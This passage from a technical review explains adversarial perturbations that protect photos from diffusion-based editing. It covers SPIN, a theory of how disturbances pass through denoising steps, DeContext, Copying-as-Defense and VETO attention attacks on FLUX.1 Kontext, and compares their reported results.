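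Other developers are removing the encoder. *PixelDiT* (2025) edits photos directly in pixels, which avoids the small errors that an autoencoder introduces and helps keep the background unchanged during local edits. It generates pictures of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with reported text-to-image scores close to those of the best latent models. Its developers wanted better pictures, not resistance to attack, but if such models replace latent ones in photo editors, perturbations aimed at an encoder will have no target. AtkPDM would also need changes, because it disturbs the middle block of a U-Net and PixelDiT consists entirely of transformers.

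## How denoising steps carry or dampen a disturbance

A diffusion editor runs its denoiser dozens of times, each time starting from the previous result. A disturbance that a perturbed photo causes early on therefore passes through all the later steps, which may shrink or enlarge it. Attacks on the latent or on a single noise prediction don't account for those later steps. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does, by comparing finished edits, but its gradient is slow to compute. Gu and colleagues argue that later denoising can weaken a disturbance created midway, and they designed SPIN to predict the finished edit without running the whole chain.

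### Estimating the finished edit in one step

Every prediction of the denoiser implies an estimate of the final latent. For a network that predicts noise, the calculation is the one that AntiPure uses, applied to latents. For a flow-matching network, which predicts a direction $v_\theta$, it is simpler:

$$\hat z_0=z_t-t\,v_\theta$$

Leaving guidance aside, a perfectly trained denoiser would return the average of all clean latents that could lie behind the noisy one. An early estimate is therefore a blend of many possible edits. SPIN uses it as follows:

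1. Edit the clean photo once and keep the final latent, $z_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Give the perturbed photo to the editor and run the first denoising step.
3. Take the next step four times with different random noise, which gives four neighbouring latents.
4. Run the denoiser once on each of them and compute the estimates $\hat z_0^{(1)},\dots,\hat z_0^{(4)}$.
5. Change the photo with PGD so that the estimates point away from $z_{\text{ref}}$, and repeat from step 2.

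With $K=4$, the quantity to maximise is the average cosine distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\langle\hat z_0^{(k)},z_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|\hat z_0^{(k)}\|_2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right)$$

The four latents represent different ways the same edit could continue. Gu and colleagues average over them because a perturbation fitted to one trajectory may fail when a new instruction makes the editor follow a different one.

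They tested SPIN on InstructPix2Pix and on a version of Stable Diffusion 3 adapted to editing. Their InstructPix2Pix sampler already adds fresh noise at every step, and SPIN doubles that noise to spread the four latents further apart. Stable Diffusion 3 normally samples without fresh noise, so SPIN adds some, along with a correction that would leave the distribution of latents unchanged at every noise level if the model were exact and the steps infinitely small.

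The gradient passes through three consecutive denoiser runs and then the encoder, however many steps the full edit takes. On Stable Diffusion 3, SPIN took 16.0 seconds per image, while PhotoGuard's diffusion attack took 311.0 seconds, about 19 times as long.

### Seen and unseen instructions

Gu and colleagues compared edits of clean and perturbed photos with six measures. Four of them are PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the Immunization Success Rate. The other two are FSIM, which compares edges and fine structure, and VIFp, which estimates how much of the reference picture's information survives. SPIN beat nine other methods on all six, for both editors, under the original instruction and under five new ones per image. The table gives two of the measures for some of the methods. SIFM is the method of Dong and colleagues. In each pair, the first number belongs to the instruction used to compute the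 perturbation and the second to the new instructions:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 3: LPIPS | Stable Diffusion 3: failed edits | InstructPix2Pix: LPIPS | InstructPix2Pix: failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.325 / 0.301 | 58% / 67% | 0.559 / 0.549 | 83% / 82% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.395 / 0.299 | 66% / 64% | 0.509 / 0.449 | 83% / 81% |
| AdvDM | 0.539 / 0.522 | 84% / 68% | 0.439 / 0.418 | 85% / 82% |
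| SIFM | 0.499 / 0.485 | 82% / 69% | 0.513 / 0.489 | 91% / 85% |
| SPIN | 0.673 / 0.570 | 90% / 85% | 0.697 / 0.554 | 94% / 91% |

Under new instructions, SPIN's advantage grows when measured by success rate, as Gu and colleagues write, but shrinks when measured by LPIPS. On InstructPix2Pix, its LPIPS lead over PhotoGuard's encoder attack falls from 0.139 to 0.006. The encoder attack weakens very little under new instructions because it never used an instruction.

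The success rates are hard to interpret on their own because Gu and colleagues give no rate for unprotected photos. On Stable Diffusion 3, the encoder attack's success rate rises from 58% to 67% under new instructions even though its LPIPS falls, so the new instructions were probably harder for the editor even without the attack.

On Stable Diffusion 3 under the original instruction, random perturbations gave an LPIPS of 0.280, so PhotoGuard's encoder attack (0.325) changed the output little more than noise did. SPIN with a single candidate reached 0.653, close to its score with four, so the one-step estimate accounts for most of the effect. Under new instructions, going from one candidate to four raised the LPIPS on InstructPix2Pix from 0.515 to 0.554 and left it at 0.570 on Stable Diffusion 3. Using eight candidates took much longer without a consistent gain.

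PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does worse than SPIN in this comparison, even though it works on the real edit and SPIN works only on an estimate. This may be partly because every method had the same optimisation budget, which for SPIN was 20 gradient steps, whereas Salman and colleagues had used 200. The diffusion attack also pulls the edit toward one chosen picture, while SPIN can change it in any way.

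None of this directly shows that denoising weakens a disturbance, and a side experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests the reverse. They pushed the editor's latent away from the clean edit at different points in sampling. Earlier pushes changed the finished picture more, even though more denoising steps followed them.

### Each later step multiplies the disturbance

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, worked out what the later steps do. (They are a different group from the Guo and colleagues who emptied Stable Diffusion's latent.) Suppose a sampler takes $M$ steps from noise $X_0$ to a final state $X_M$, and something slightly disturbs step $i$ by an amount $e_i$. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of that step. The total disturbance $\Delta X$ then follows a simple rule:

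$$\Delta X_{i+1}\approx J_i\,\Delta X_i+e_i$$

Each step transforms the disturbance it receives and adds a new one. Applying the rule from the first step to the last, and then the decoder's Jacobian $J_D$ if the model has a decoder, gives the change in the finished picture $Y$:

$$\Delta Y\approx J_D\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}J_{M-1}\cdots J_{i+1}\,e_i$$

Each denoising step multiplies the disturbance by a factor, as each layer of an autoencoder does, but new disturbances can also enter at every step. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the continuous-time version, a differential equation in which the model's Jacobian acts on the disturbance accumulated so far.

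The contributions add as vectors. Two contributions of equal size add up to twice either one if they reach the output in the same direction, and cancel if they reach it in opposite directions. When they cancel, the output image is unchanged even though the intermediate steps differed.

### Path cost bounds the change without determining it

To compare disturbances fairly, Guo and colleagues needed a measure of strength. They use the KL divergence between two distributions of whole trajectories, one from the disturbed sampler and one from the undisturbed one, and name it the path cost. If the sampler adds noise of variance $\nu_i$ at step $i$ and the disturbance shifts the mean of that step by $e_i$, the cost is

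$$C=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i\frac{\|e_i\|_2^2}{\nu_i}$$

The same shift costs more at a step with little noise, because it stands out more.

The finished picture is only the end of the trajectory. Somebody who sees only the end cannot tell the two samplers apart better than somebody who sees every step. The path cost therefore splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$C=\underbrace{C_Y}_{\text{visible in the output}}+\underbrace{C_{\text{bridge}}}_{\text{different routes to the same output}}$$

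The change in the output distribution can be anything from zero to the path cost $C$. Guo and colleagues illustrate this range in a small example with 24 denoising steps and bell-curve distributions. They compare two sequences of shifts, each with a path cost of 2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In one sequence the shifts reinforce each other, and the output distribution changes by 1.96 nats. In the other they cancel exactly, so the output distribution doesn't change.

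Li and van der Schaar (2023), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, had reached the stronger result that every step passes on at least all the error it receives and adds its own. They measure error as the KL divergence between the model's noisy images and real images with noise added. But splitting the error of a single step as above gives an upper limit instead, since the error after the step can be at most the sum of the two. Both results can hold only if the error exactly equals that sum, so that no step loses any. This must follow from their assumptions, one of which is that the denoiser's output has the same distribution whatever its input. That assumption seems too strong for an attack, whose purpose is to change the denoiser's output. The errors they measured did grow from step to step, but these were the models' own errors rather than the effects of an attack.

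### Three samplers without a conditioning image

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on JiT, a transformer that denoises pixels; ADM, the pixel model that Xue and Chen called Guided Diffusion; and DiT, a latent model. All three generate a picture from a class label, such as a dog breed, and take no photo as input, so these experiments disturb the sampler rather than a conditioning image.

They divided 128 sampling steps into eight windows of 16 and disturbed one window at a time, always at the same path cost within a model. The disturbances were wave patterns, ranging from a constant shift in brightness to fine stripes. For each pattern, they ran the sampler with a positive and a negative disturbance, using the same random noise, and measured how far the outputs moved apart.

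In the smaller JiT model, every pattern had its largest effect when added in the first window. A brightness shift changed the output by 3.31 when added in the first window and by 0.019 when added in the last. In ADM, a brightness shift also had its largest effect in the first window, but a wave that repeats eight times across the picture had its largest effect in the fourth. In DiT, the window with the largest effect moved from the third for a constant pattern to the fifth for the finest stripes. The later peaks for finer patterns fit the usual order of generation, in which outlines form before details. A fine pattern added too early probably disappears with the noise before the model starts to generate details.

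Comparing windows at equal path cost exaggerates the difference between early and late ones, because late steps have little noise and the same cost allows only a small shift. Guo and colleagues don't correct for this, but a rough calculation from the published JiT settings can. By that calculation, the total shift in the last window was about a tenth of that in the first. Per unit of shift, a brightness disturbance added in the first window reached the output at about 23 times its original size, compared with 2.4 times for the fourth window and 1.3 times for the last. For the wave with eight repeats, the factors were 2.6 in the first window and 1.0 in the last. In this model, later steps therefore enlarged early disturbances, especially coarse ones.

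The formula is exact only for infinitely small disturbances. On 32 DiT trajectories, it correctly predicted which window would respond most, but the measured peaks were 37%, 48% and 88% of the predicted peaks for the three patterns tested.

A second experiment used disturbances that arise in practice. Some samplers save time by reusing an old prediction for several steps instead of running the network again. Guo and colleagues did this in one window at a time and used the formula to rank eight windows by predicted damage to the picture. The rank correlation between predicted and measured damage was at least 0.95 in all four models (JiT comes in two sizes). Ranking the windows by the size of the errors where they entered gave correlations between −0.90 and 0.50, and ranking them by path cost gave only negative correlations. Eight windows per model is a small sample, but the result was much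 the same in every model, so an error's size where it enters is evidently a poor guide to its effect.

How large a disturbance appears also depends on how it is measured. An average can stay the same while the distribution of pictures changes, for instance if half get brighter and half get darker. A small shift can also be important if the quantity normally varies little from picture to picture. In JiT, the wave with eight repeats moved by only 0.38 and brightness by 3.31, but relative to each quantity's normal variation, the wave moved almost four times as far as brightness.

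### When the photo enters at every step

The extension to a conditioning image that follows is original reasoning, not a result of Guo and colleagues or of any other work cited. Suppose the perturbation shifts the photo's latent by $\Delta c$. Let $B_i$ be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of this latent on step $i$ while the current state stays fixed. The disturbance at step $i$ is then $e_i=B_i\,\Delta c$. If the photo also determines the starting state, a further term appears:

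$$\Delta Y\approx J_D\Big[\underbrace{J_{M-1}\cdots J_0\,\Delta X_0}_{\text{through the start}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}J_{M-1}\cdots J_{i+1}B_i\,\Delta c}_{\text{through every step}}\Big]$$

SDEdit uses the input photo only once, adding noise to it to make the starting point, so a change to the photo affects the output only through the starting term. InstructPix2Pix starts from pure noise and takes the photo as an input at every denoising step, which leaves only the sum over steps.

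A toy example with a single number instead of a picture shows how different the two can be. Let every step multiply a disturbance by 0.9, and let there be 50 steps. A disturbance of size 1 in the starting state shrinks to

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005$$

or about half a percent. If the photo instead adds a disturbance of 0.1 at each step, the oldest contributions fade but new ones keep arriving:

$$0.1\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{49})=1-0.9^{50}\approx0.99$$

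If the contributions alternate in sign, most of them cancel:

$$0.1\,(1-0.9+0.9^2-\dots-0.9^{49})=0.1\cdot\frac{1-0.9^{50}}{1.9}\approx0.05$$

The contributions are the same size in the last two cases, but their totals differ by a factor of 19. An attacker can't choose the sign of each step's contribution, because one photo supplies the same $\Delta c$ at every step, and can only look for a $\Delta c$ whose contributions reinforce each other. An objective computed from a single noise prediction doesn't measure this reinforcement between steps. SPIN's estimate covers the first three predictions.

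In the toy, the latest contributions count most, and the last 20 steps supply 0.88 of the total of 0.99. *Scale Your Instructions* (2025) found the opposite in a model that handles both generation and editing. Replacing the photo and the instruction with blanks after step 20 of 50 hardly changed the picture. If the toy's photo entered only during the first 20 steps, the total would be 0.04. An attack on such an editor can therefore work only if the later steps preserve or enlarge the disturbance from the early ones, as they did in JiT.

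The toy example also shrinks all differences equally. A denoiser that reduced every difference in its starting state to half a percent would erase the photo along with the perturbation, making SDEdit useless for editing. A working denoiser has to preserve differences that look like picture content and shrink those that look like noise. Whether a perturbation survives therefore depends on what it looks like when it reaches the denoiser. The faint pixel pattern looks like noise, but the encoder can turn it into a latent that decodes to visible shapes, which the denoiser may preserve as content.

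### One entry under noise

SDEdit runs only some of the denoising steps. Meng and colleagues recommend a starting noise level $t_0$ between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, about 15 of 50 steps remain, and the toy disturbance would keep 21% of its size. At 0.6, 30 steps remain, and it would keep 4%. The added noise also covers more of the perturbation at the higher level.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), the paper that introduced purification by diffusion, gives a theorem about this covering. As one adds noise, the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and perturbed pictures steadily falls. It can still be large when the denoising begins. For a single photo, the two noisy versions are bell curves of equal width with shifted centres, and their divergence is

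$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

For a photo of 256 by 256 pixels in a pixel model, with every colour value changed by 8/255 and equal weights for photo and noise, the formula gives 387 nats. Because SDEdit uses the photo nowhere else, this is the whole path cost of the attack. It is more than a thousand times the path cost of the disturbances that Guo and colleagues tested, which was 0.03 nats in the pixel models and 0.32 nats in DiT.

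A bound of 387 nats would allow a completely different picture, but Xue and Chen found that perturbations of this size barely change the edits pixel models make. Nearly all of the difference must therefore be lost during denoising or end up in details too faint to see. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the precise mechanism behind diffusion-based purification as still unclear.

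In latent models, the denoising steps can apparently also repair a picture without recovering the photo. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) perturbed photos with PhotoGuard and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using image-to-image generation, in which the photo enters once. They scored how well each edit matched its prompt. Depending on the prompt and the score, 54% to 68% of the perturbed photos gave edits that matched at least as well as those of the clean photos. For edits that changed only the style, the share was 68% to 78%. Random noise in place of the perturbation also improved the match on average.

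Tang and colleagues conclude that protection may help the person it is meant to stop. They attribute this to noisier latents at every step, which give the prompt more influence over the output. However, a figure of 54% is close to the even split expected if the perturbation had no effect on the match. A good match with the prompt also doesn't show that the edit kept the photo's subject. If the perturbation removes the photo's content from the latent, the later steps can replace it with a plausible picture of whatever the prompt describes. That would satisfy somebody who only wanted a picture of an aeroplane, but not somebody who wanted to put a particular person into a fake scene.

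### Repeated entry without noise

When an editor receives the photo at every denoising step, added noise doesn't mask the perturbation, and the denoiser can't remove it once and for all because it enters again at each step. Both of SPIN's test editors work this way. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, also describes an editing version that stacks the photo's latent with the noisy latent, as InstructPix2Pix does.

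In InstructPix2Pix, the user's settings determine how strongly the perturbation enters. The model makes three predictions per step: one without photo or text, one with the photo only, and one with both. Brooks and colleagues combine them using an image scale $s_I$ and a text scale $s_T$. If a perturbation changes the photo-only prediction by $d_I$ and the prediction with both inputs by $d_{IT}$, the combined prediction changes by

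$$s_I\,d_I+s_T\,(d_{IT}-d_I)$$

Brooks and colleagues set $s_T$ to 7.5 and varied $s_I$ between 1.0 and 2.2 when they compared their model with SDEdit. At these settings, guidance multiplies a perturbation that affects both predictions equally by 1.0 to 2.2. If the perturbation affects them differently, for instance by disturbing how the model relates the text to the photo, guidance multiplies the difference by 7.5. A user can lower $s_I$ to weaken a perturbation, but the edit then follows the photo less closely, the same compromise as with SDEdit's noise level.

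Choi and colleagues exploit repeated entry in inpainting models. Because these models draw a detailed face at the very first step, DiffusionGuard attacks only that step and makes the predicted noise as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\varepsilon_\theta(x_T,\,T,\,M,\,x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise and $M$ is the mask. The attack needs one denoiser run per gradient step. Choi and colleagues tested it on 42 images with five masks and ten prompts each, under a perturbation budget of 16/255. They scored how well the change from photo to edit matched the change described in the prompt. With the mask used to compute the perturbation, DiffusionGuard lowered this score from 24.4 to 19.0, and PhotoGuard lowered it to 21.2. With four other masks, DiffusionGuard lowered it from 24.3 to 21.8, and PhotoGuard lowered it to 23.3. Part of DiffusionGuard's advantage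 with the other masks comes from varying the mask while computing the perturbation.

DiffusionGuard's objective covers only the first denoising step, but the model receives the perturbed photo at every later step too. The method's success therefore doesn't show that a disturbance of the first step survives on its own, since the photo may renew it at later steps.

Feeding the photo in repeatedly doesn't make an editor easy to attack, either. InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 3 both receive the photo at every denoising step, but PhotoGuard's encoder attack changed InstructPix2Pix's edits a great deal and Stable Diffusion 3's only slightly more than random noise did. The two editors have different encoders and denoisers, and different factors $J_i$ and $B_i$. These factors can't be worked out from an ideal denoiser, because Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Your Conditional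 Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that models with a conditioning input consistently depart from the ideal denoising process, however large the model or its training set.

InstructPix2Pix takes the photo's latent as an input at every step, so an experimenter could measure the factors by supplying the perturbed latent at one step and the clean one at all the others, then comparing the result with the clean edit. Repeating this for every step would show at which steps the perturbation changes the edit most. Supplying the perturbed latent at all steps would show whether the separate contributions reinforce each other or cancel.

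## FLUX.1 Kontext: disturbance through attention

InstructPix2Pix pairs each position in the output image with the matching part of the input photo. FLUX.1 Kontext, whose denoiser is a transformer, has no such fixed pairing, and the photo's content reaches the output only through attention. An attack on attention can therefore produce an output that no longer resembles the photo but is still a good-quality image.

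### How attention brings the photo in

Kontext's encoder and a grouping step turn a 512 by 512 pixel photo into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) count 2,560 tokens in the whole sequence: 512 for the text, 1,024 target tokens for the picture being generated and 1,024 context tokens for the photo. Batifol and colleagues describe how the sequence first passes through double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, and then through 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for all tokens.

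In each block, the network computes three vectors for every token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. The part that falls on the set $C$ of context tokens, averaged over all target tokens $T$, is the context share:

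$$r_{\text{ctx}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in C}A_{ij}$$

Each block runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, so in practice the context share is also averaged over heads and blocks.

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a moderate shift in them can nearly eliminate attention to the photo. Suppose a target token gives half its attention to the context, and a perturbation lowers all the context scores by 3. The context share drops from 50% to $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 5%. The other 45 percentage points go to the text and target tokens, which still give the model plenty of information.

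### The two experiments behind DeContext

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the standard attack, running PGD on the photo to maximise Kontext's training loss, the flow-matching error. This baseline, which they call Diff-PGD, produced mild blur and odd lighting, but the face stayed recognisable. They conclude that the conditioning is too strong to break by attacking the loss. Another possible reason is that changes in lighting can greatly increase a squared error without hiding the face.

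They then kept the photo unchanged and manually removed the attention from target tokens to context tokens during generation. The person no longer appeared in the output, which depended only on the text prompt. They show this with example images and no measurements, but the result led them to target this attention in their attack.

### Computing the perturbation

DeContext searches for a perturbation that has the same effect as the manual cut. It uses PGD to maximise

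$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeContext}}=1-r_{\text{ctx}}$$

while the model's weights stay fixed. The context share depends on the prompt, the noise level and the random noise, so each gradient step draws one of each at random. The prompts come from a pool of 60, with ten each for facial expressions, accessories, postures, changes of appearance, new scenes and combinations of these.

To find out when the input photo matters most, Shen and colleagues gave Kontext one photo as both context and target, with the prompt "a photo of this person". At each noise level, they measured the average size of the loss gradient with respect to each set of tokens. The context tokens had larger gradients than the target tokens at the early, noisy steps and smaller ones at the later steps. The set-up favours this result, because a target with little noise already shows everything the context could supply. But the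 result agrees with the finding in *Scale Your Instructions* that the input photo has little influence on the later steps.

DeContext therefore samples only timesteps from 980 to 1,000, the noisiest 2% of the range. The target is almost pure noise at these timesteps, so the attack can substitute random noise for it and doesn't need a finished edit.

The context share also varies with depth. Before the attack, it was high in the early and middle blocks. Shen and colleagues tried attacking three sets of blocks and measured the similarity between the faces in the photo and the output. Attacking the first 26 single-stream blocks reduced the similarity to 0.13, the last 26 to 0.20, and all the double-stream blocks only to 0.52. They chose the first 26. After the attack, the context share was lower in every block, including those the loss did not include.

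### Results on faces

The test used 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with one photo per person and 30 outputs per photo and prompt. PGD took 800 steps of 0.005 under a budget of 0.1. Shen and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but Abdel Magid and colleagues reran the method with the same step size on pixels scaled from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.1 is about 13 levels out of 255 on that scale and about 26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

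Most of the baselines attack other models. Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and CAAT serve here to poison DreamBooth fine-tuning, and FaceLock protects faces against InstructPix2Pix. BRISQUE estimates visible distortion without a reference picture, and lower is better. In each cell of the table, the first number is for VGGFace2 and the second for CelebA-HQ, with the prompt "a photo of this person":

| Method | Model under attack | Identity similarity | Outputs with no detectable face | BRISQUE |
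|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Kontext | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0% / 0% | 16 / 14 |
| Diff-PGD | Kontext | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0% / 1% | 74 / 74 |
| DeContext | Kontext | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0% / 0% | 24 / 21 |
| FaceLock | InstructPix2Pix | 0.19 / 0.51 | 1% / 0% | 31 / 30 |
| AdvDM | DreamBooth | 0.20 / 0.35 | 30% / 7% | 36 / 23 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | DreamBooth | 0.21 / 0.36 | 76% / 73% | 37 / 39 |
| CAAT | DreamBooth | 0.17 / 0.32 | 80% / 60% | 39 / 46 |

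Only the first three rows allow a direct comparison, and DeContext performs much better there. In a survey of 20 people, DeContext received more first-place rankings than Anti-DreamBooth, CAAT, AdvDM and FaceLock combined, but that comparison isn't direct either.

Shen and colleagues report a drop of over 70% in face recognition accuracy, but they measured average similarity, not the share of faces that a recognition system would match. For the prompt in the table, similarity fell by 79% and 85%. For "a dslr portrait of this person", it fell by about two thirds, from 0.71 to 0.23 and from 0.61 to 0.20.

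They also tried four editing instructions on CelebA-HQ:

| Instruction | Similarity, clean photo | Similarity, perturbed photo | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make this person very angry." | 0.60 | 0.07 | 88% |
| "Add glasses to this person." | 0.60 | 0.14 | 77% |
| "This person is wearing a smoky eye makeup." | 0.75 | 0.21 | 72% |
| "This person is looking at the mirror." | 0.72 | 0.36 | 50% |

The instruction about glasses appears word for word in the pool used to compute the perturbations, and the pool contains instructions similar to those about anger and make-up. The instruction about the mirror has no counterpart in the pool, and it gave the smallest fall. Four instructions are too few to establish a pattern, but the perturbation's effect may depend on the pool more than the average suggests.

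Halving the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 left a similarity of 0.40 on VGGFace2 and 0.36 on CelebA-HQ, while raising it to 0.15 hardly improved the results. The method also worked on photos of 50 objects, where it reduced the similarity between outputs and photos by 58% over six prompts, on a measure that responds mainly to shape and structure.

Shen and colleagues applied the same method to Step1X-Edit, another editor with a diffusion transformer, using 50 CelebA-HQ outputs per person and prompt. The similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.13 for the plain photo prompt, from 0.67 to 0.16 for the portrait, from 0.67 to 0.17 for make-up and from 0.57 to 0.08 for a beard. They appear to have computed new perturbations on Step1X-Edit, so the results show that the method works on a second model but don't test whether a perturbation made for Kontext transfers to it, which they leave to future work.

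### A clean picture of somebody else

DeContext makes the model produce a normal-looking portrait of a stranger, whereas attacks on Stable Diffusion usually corrupt the picture. A face detector found a face in every DeContext output, but in only about a quarter of the outputs after Anti-DreamBooth. Diff-PGD distorts the image heavily but leaves the person recognisable.

The outputs are slightly worse than unattacked ones. Shen and colleagues report that quality typically falls by less than 20%, which holds for a face-specific score that fell from 0.76 to about 0.65. But BRISQUE, where higher scores mean worse quality, rose by about half for the plain photo prompt and more than tripled, from 12 to 39, for the portrait prompt on CelebA-HQ.

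Whether such an output counts as a failed edit depends on the definition. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested DeContext on 20 real portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photos, with 15 instructions each and a budget of 12/255. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful only if it carried out the instruction, kept the person's identity and had no major flaws. PickScore measures how well the output matches a caption of the requested edit. The first number in each cell is for the portraits, the second for the full-body photos:

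| Method | Successful edits | PickScore | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 82% / 82% | 21.1 / 22.4 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 78% / 82% | 20.9 / 22.3 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| Diff-PGD | 52% / 44% | 20.5 / 21.4 | 0.75 / 0.52 |
| DeContext | 21% / 25% | 21.8 / 22.3 | 0.35 / 0.28 |

DeContext's outputs match the instruction as well as ordinary edits do, but they show the wrong person. That is a good result for somebody who fears a fake picture of themselves, but an editing service would see it as a serious fault, and an automatic check of image quality might miss it. The table also makes Diff-PGD look more effective, since it spoiled a third to nearly half of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded, although it left the portraits' faces mostly recognisable.

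DeContext failed when Shen and colleagues asked for a mountain hiking scene with a climbing pose and a backpack, and the perturbation changed little beyond the size of the person. Their explanation is that the model takes such a scene almost entirely from the text, so there is little attention to the photo for DeContext to suppress.

### Attention attacks on U-Net editors

Older editors such as InstructPix2Pix use attention differently. Their U-Net receives the photo through extra input channels, and cross-attention connects positions in the image with words of the instruction. An attack on cross-attention can therefore only disturb where the edit is applied, because the photo still reaches the model through those channels.

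Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, do this with a mask $M$ over the region with the most attention to the prompt, which they recompute for each noise level. Their attack lowers the attention $\mathrm{Att}$ inside the mask and raises it outside, by minimising

$$\|\mathrm{Att}\odot M\|_F^2-\|\mathrm{Att}\odot(1-M)\|_F^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays position by position. A further term pushes the denoiser's noise prediction away from its prediction for the clean photo.

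The experiments used 200 images, a budget of 0.03 and 100 gradient steps. On InstructPix2Pix, the LPIPS between clean and perturbed edits was 0.486 under the original instruction and 0.465 under new ones. The gain is small, since the best earlier method, the score distillation attack of Xue and colleagues, reached 0.479 and 0.450. The attention term accounts for most of the effect under the original instruction, where it reached 0.482 on its own, compared with 0.451 for the noise term.

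The failures look quite different from DeContext's. The instruction "make the grass purple" turned the whole picture purple. When told to turn the clouds into a storm, the model replaced the sea with a field of grass and removed the boat.

### What travels by which route

The DeContext loss covers only the direct route from context tokens to target tokens. Information from the photo can also reach the target tokens indirectly, because text tokens attend to the context and target tokens attend to the text.

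Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, measured both routes in FLUX.2, Kontext's successor. They blocked one route at a time in every layer and had a language model judge whether a property of the photo was missing from the output:

| Blocked route | Colour lost | Style lost | Person's identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context to target (direct) | 13% | 16% | 77% |
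| Context to text | 86% | 97% | 46% |

Identity mostly takes the direct route, which supports DeContext's choice of target for faces. Colour and style mostly go through the text tokens, so DeContext would probably do little to keep an artist's style from being copied, though nobody has tested this. The two routes are also less separate than Ge and colleagues suggest. Their judge found that identity was lost in 46% of edits with the text route blocked, although they write that blocking it barely affects identity.

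The indirect route is through the padding, the blank tokens that extend a short instruction to the standard length. Copying only the padding's activations from one edit into another carried over the first photo's colour in 85% of cases and its style in 82%. Copying only the instruction tokens' activations carried over almost nothing. Style had reached the text tokens by the eighth double-stream block, and colour by the tenth single-stream block.

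Qwen-Image-Edit has a similar division by design. A vision-language model processes the photo together with the instruction, and a separate autoencoder supplies the photo's exact appearance. The text tokens therefore already contain content from the photo before the first attention block, and an attack that suppresses only the direct route would not remove it.

### Raising attention instead of lowering it

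Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that suppression is the wrong goal because the model can still follow the instruction. In an experiment on Kontext, they manually set the context share of every target token to 0 or 1 in a growing number of early double-stream blocks. With the share at 0, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. With the share at 1, it increasingly reproduced the photo, and a plain black photo produced a black output.

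The Copying-as-Defense attack pushes the context share $m_i$ of each target token toward 1 by minimising the average of $(1-m_i)^2$ over the first ten double-stream blocks. It needs no pool of prompts and can stop the computation after the tenth block. Computing one perturbation took 10.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for DeContext. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, 16% of portrait edits and 5% of full-body edits on Kontext succeeded, and the PickScore fell to about 18.7 in both sets. On FIBO Edit, another transformer editor, the attack did far better than the other methods on portraits, but on full-body photos 56% of edits still succeeded, compared with 48% under Diff-PGD.

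Some of their reasoning is weaker than these results. If the editor returned the photo, the face would closely match the original, but the identity similarity was only 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body photos, about the same as after DeContext. They describe the outputs as often lossy copies, and with similarity this low, many must be poor copies.

They also argue that suppression works less well on full-body photos, because DeContext averages over all tokens and a face may cover only 49 of the 1,024. But with DeContext applied, nearly the same share of edits on Kontext succeeded for both kinds of photo.

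To isolate the effect of the attack's direction, they compared minimising and maximising attention in the same double-stream blocks. After minimising, 81% of edits still succeeded, compared with 5% after maximising. However, Shen and colleagues had already found that suppressing attention works poorly in those blocks. DeContext itself, which targets the single-stream blocks, left 25% of edits successful.

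### Spreading attention evenly

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, make attention indiscriminate. For a target token with context share $m$, let $q$ be the distribution of that share over the context tokens, and let $H(q)$ be its entropy, which is highest when all tokens get equal weight. VETO maximises

$$-\sum_{j\in C}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}=m\,H(q)-m\log m$$

and the same quantity for attention from context to target tokens. With 1,024 context tokens, a target token that spreads half its attention evenly over them contributes 3.8, and one that spreads all of it contributes 6.9. The objective therefore rewards more attention to the photo as long as it is evenly spread. Since attention returns a weighted average, the target token then receives a blend of the whole photo instead of the detail it needs.

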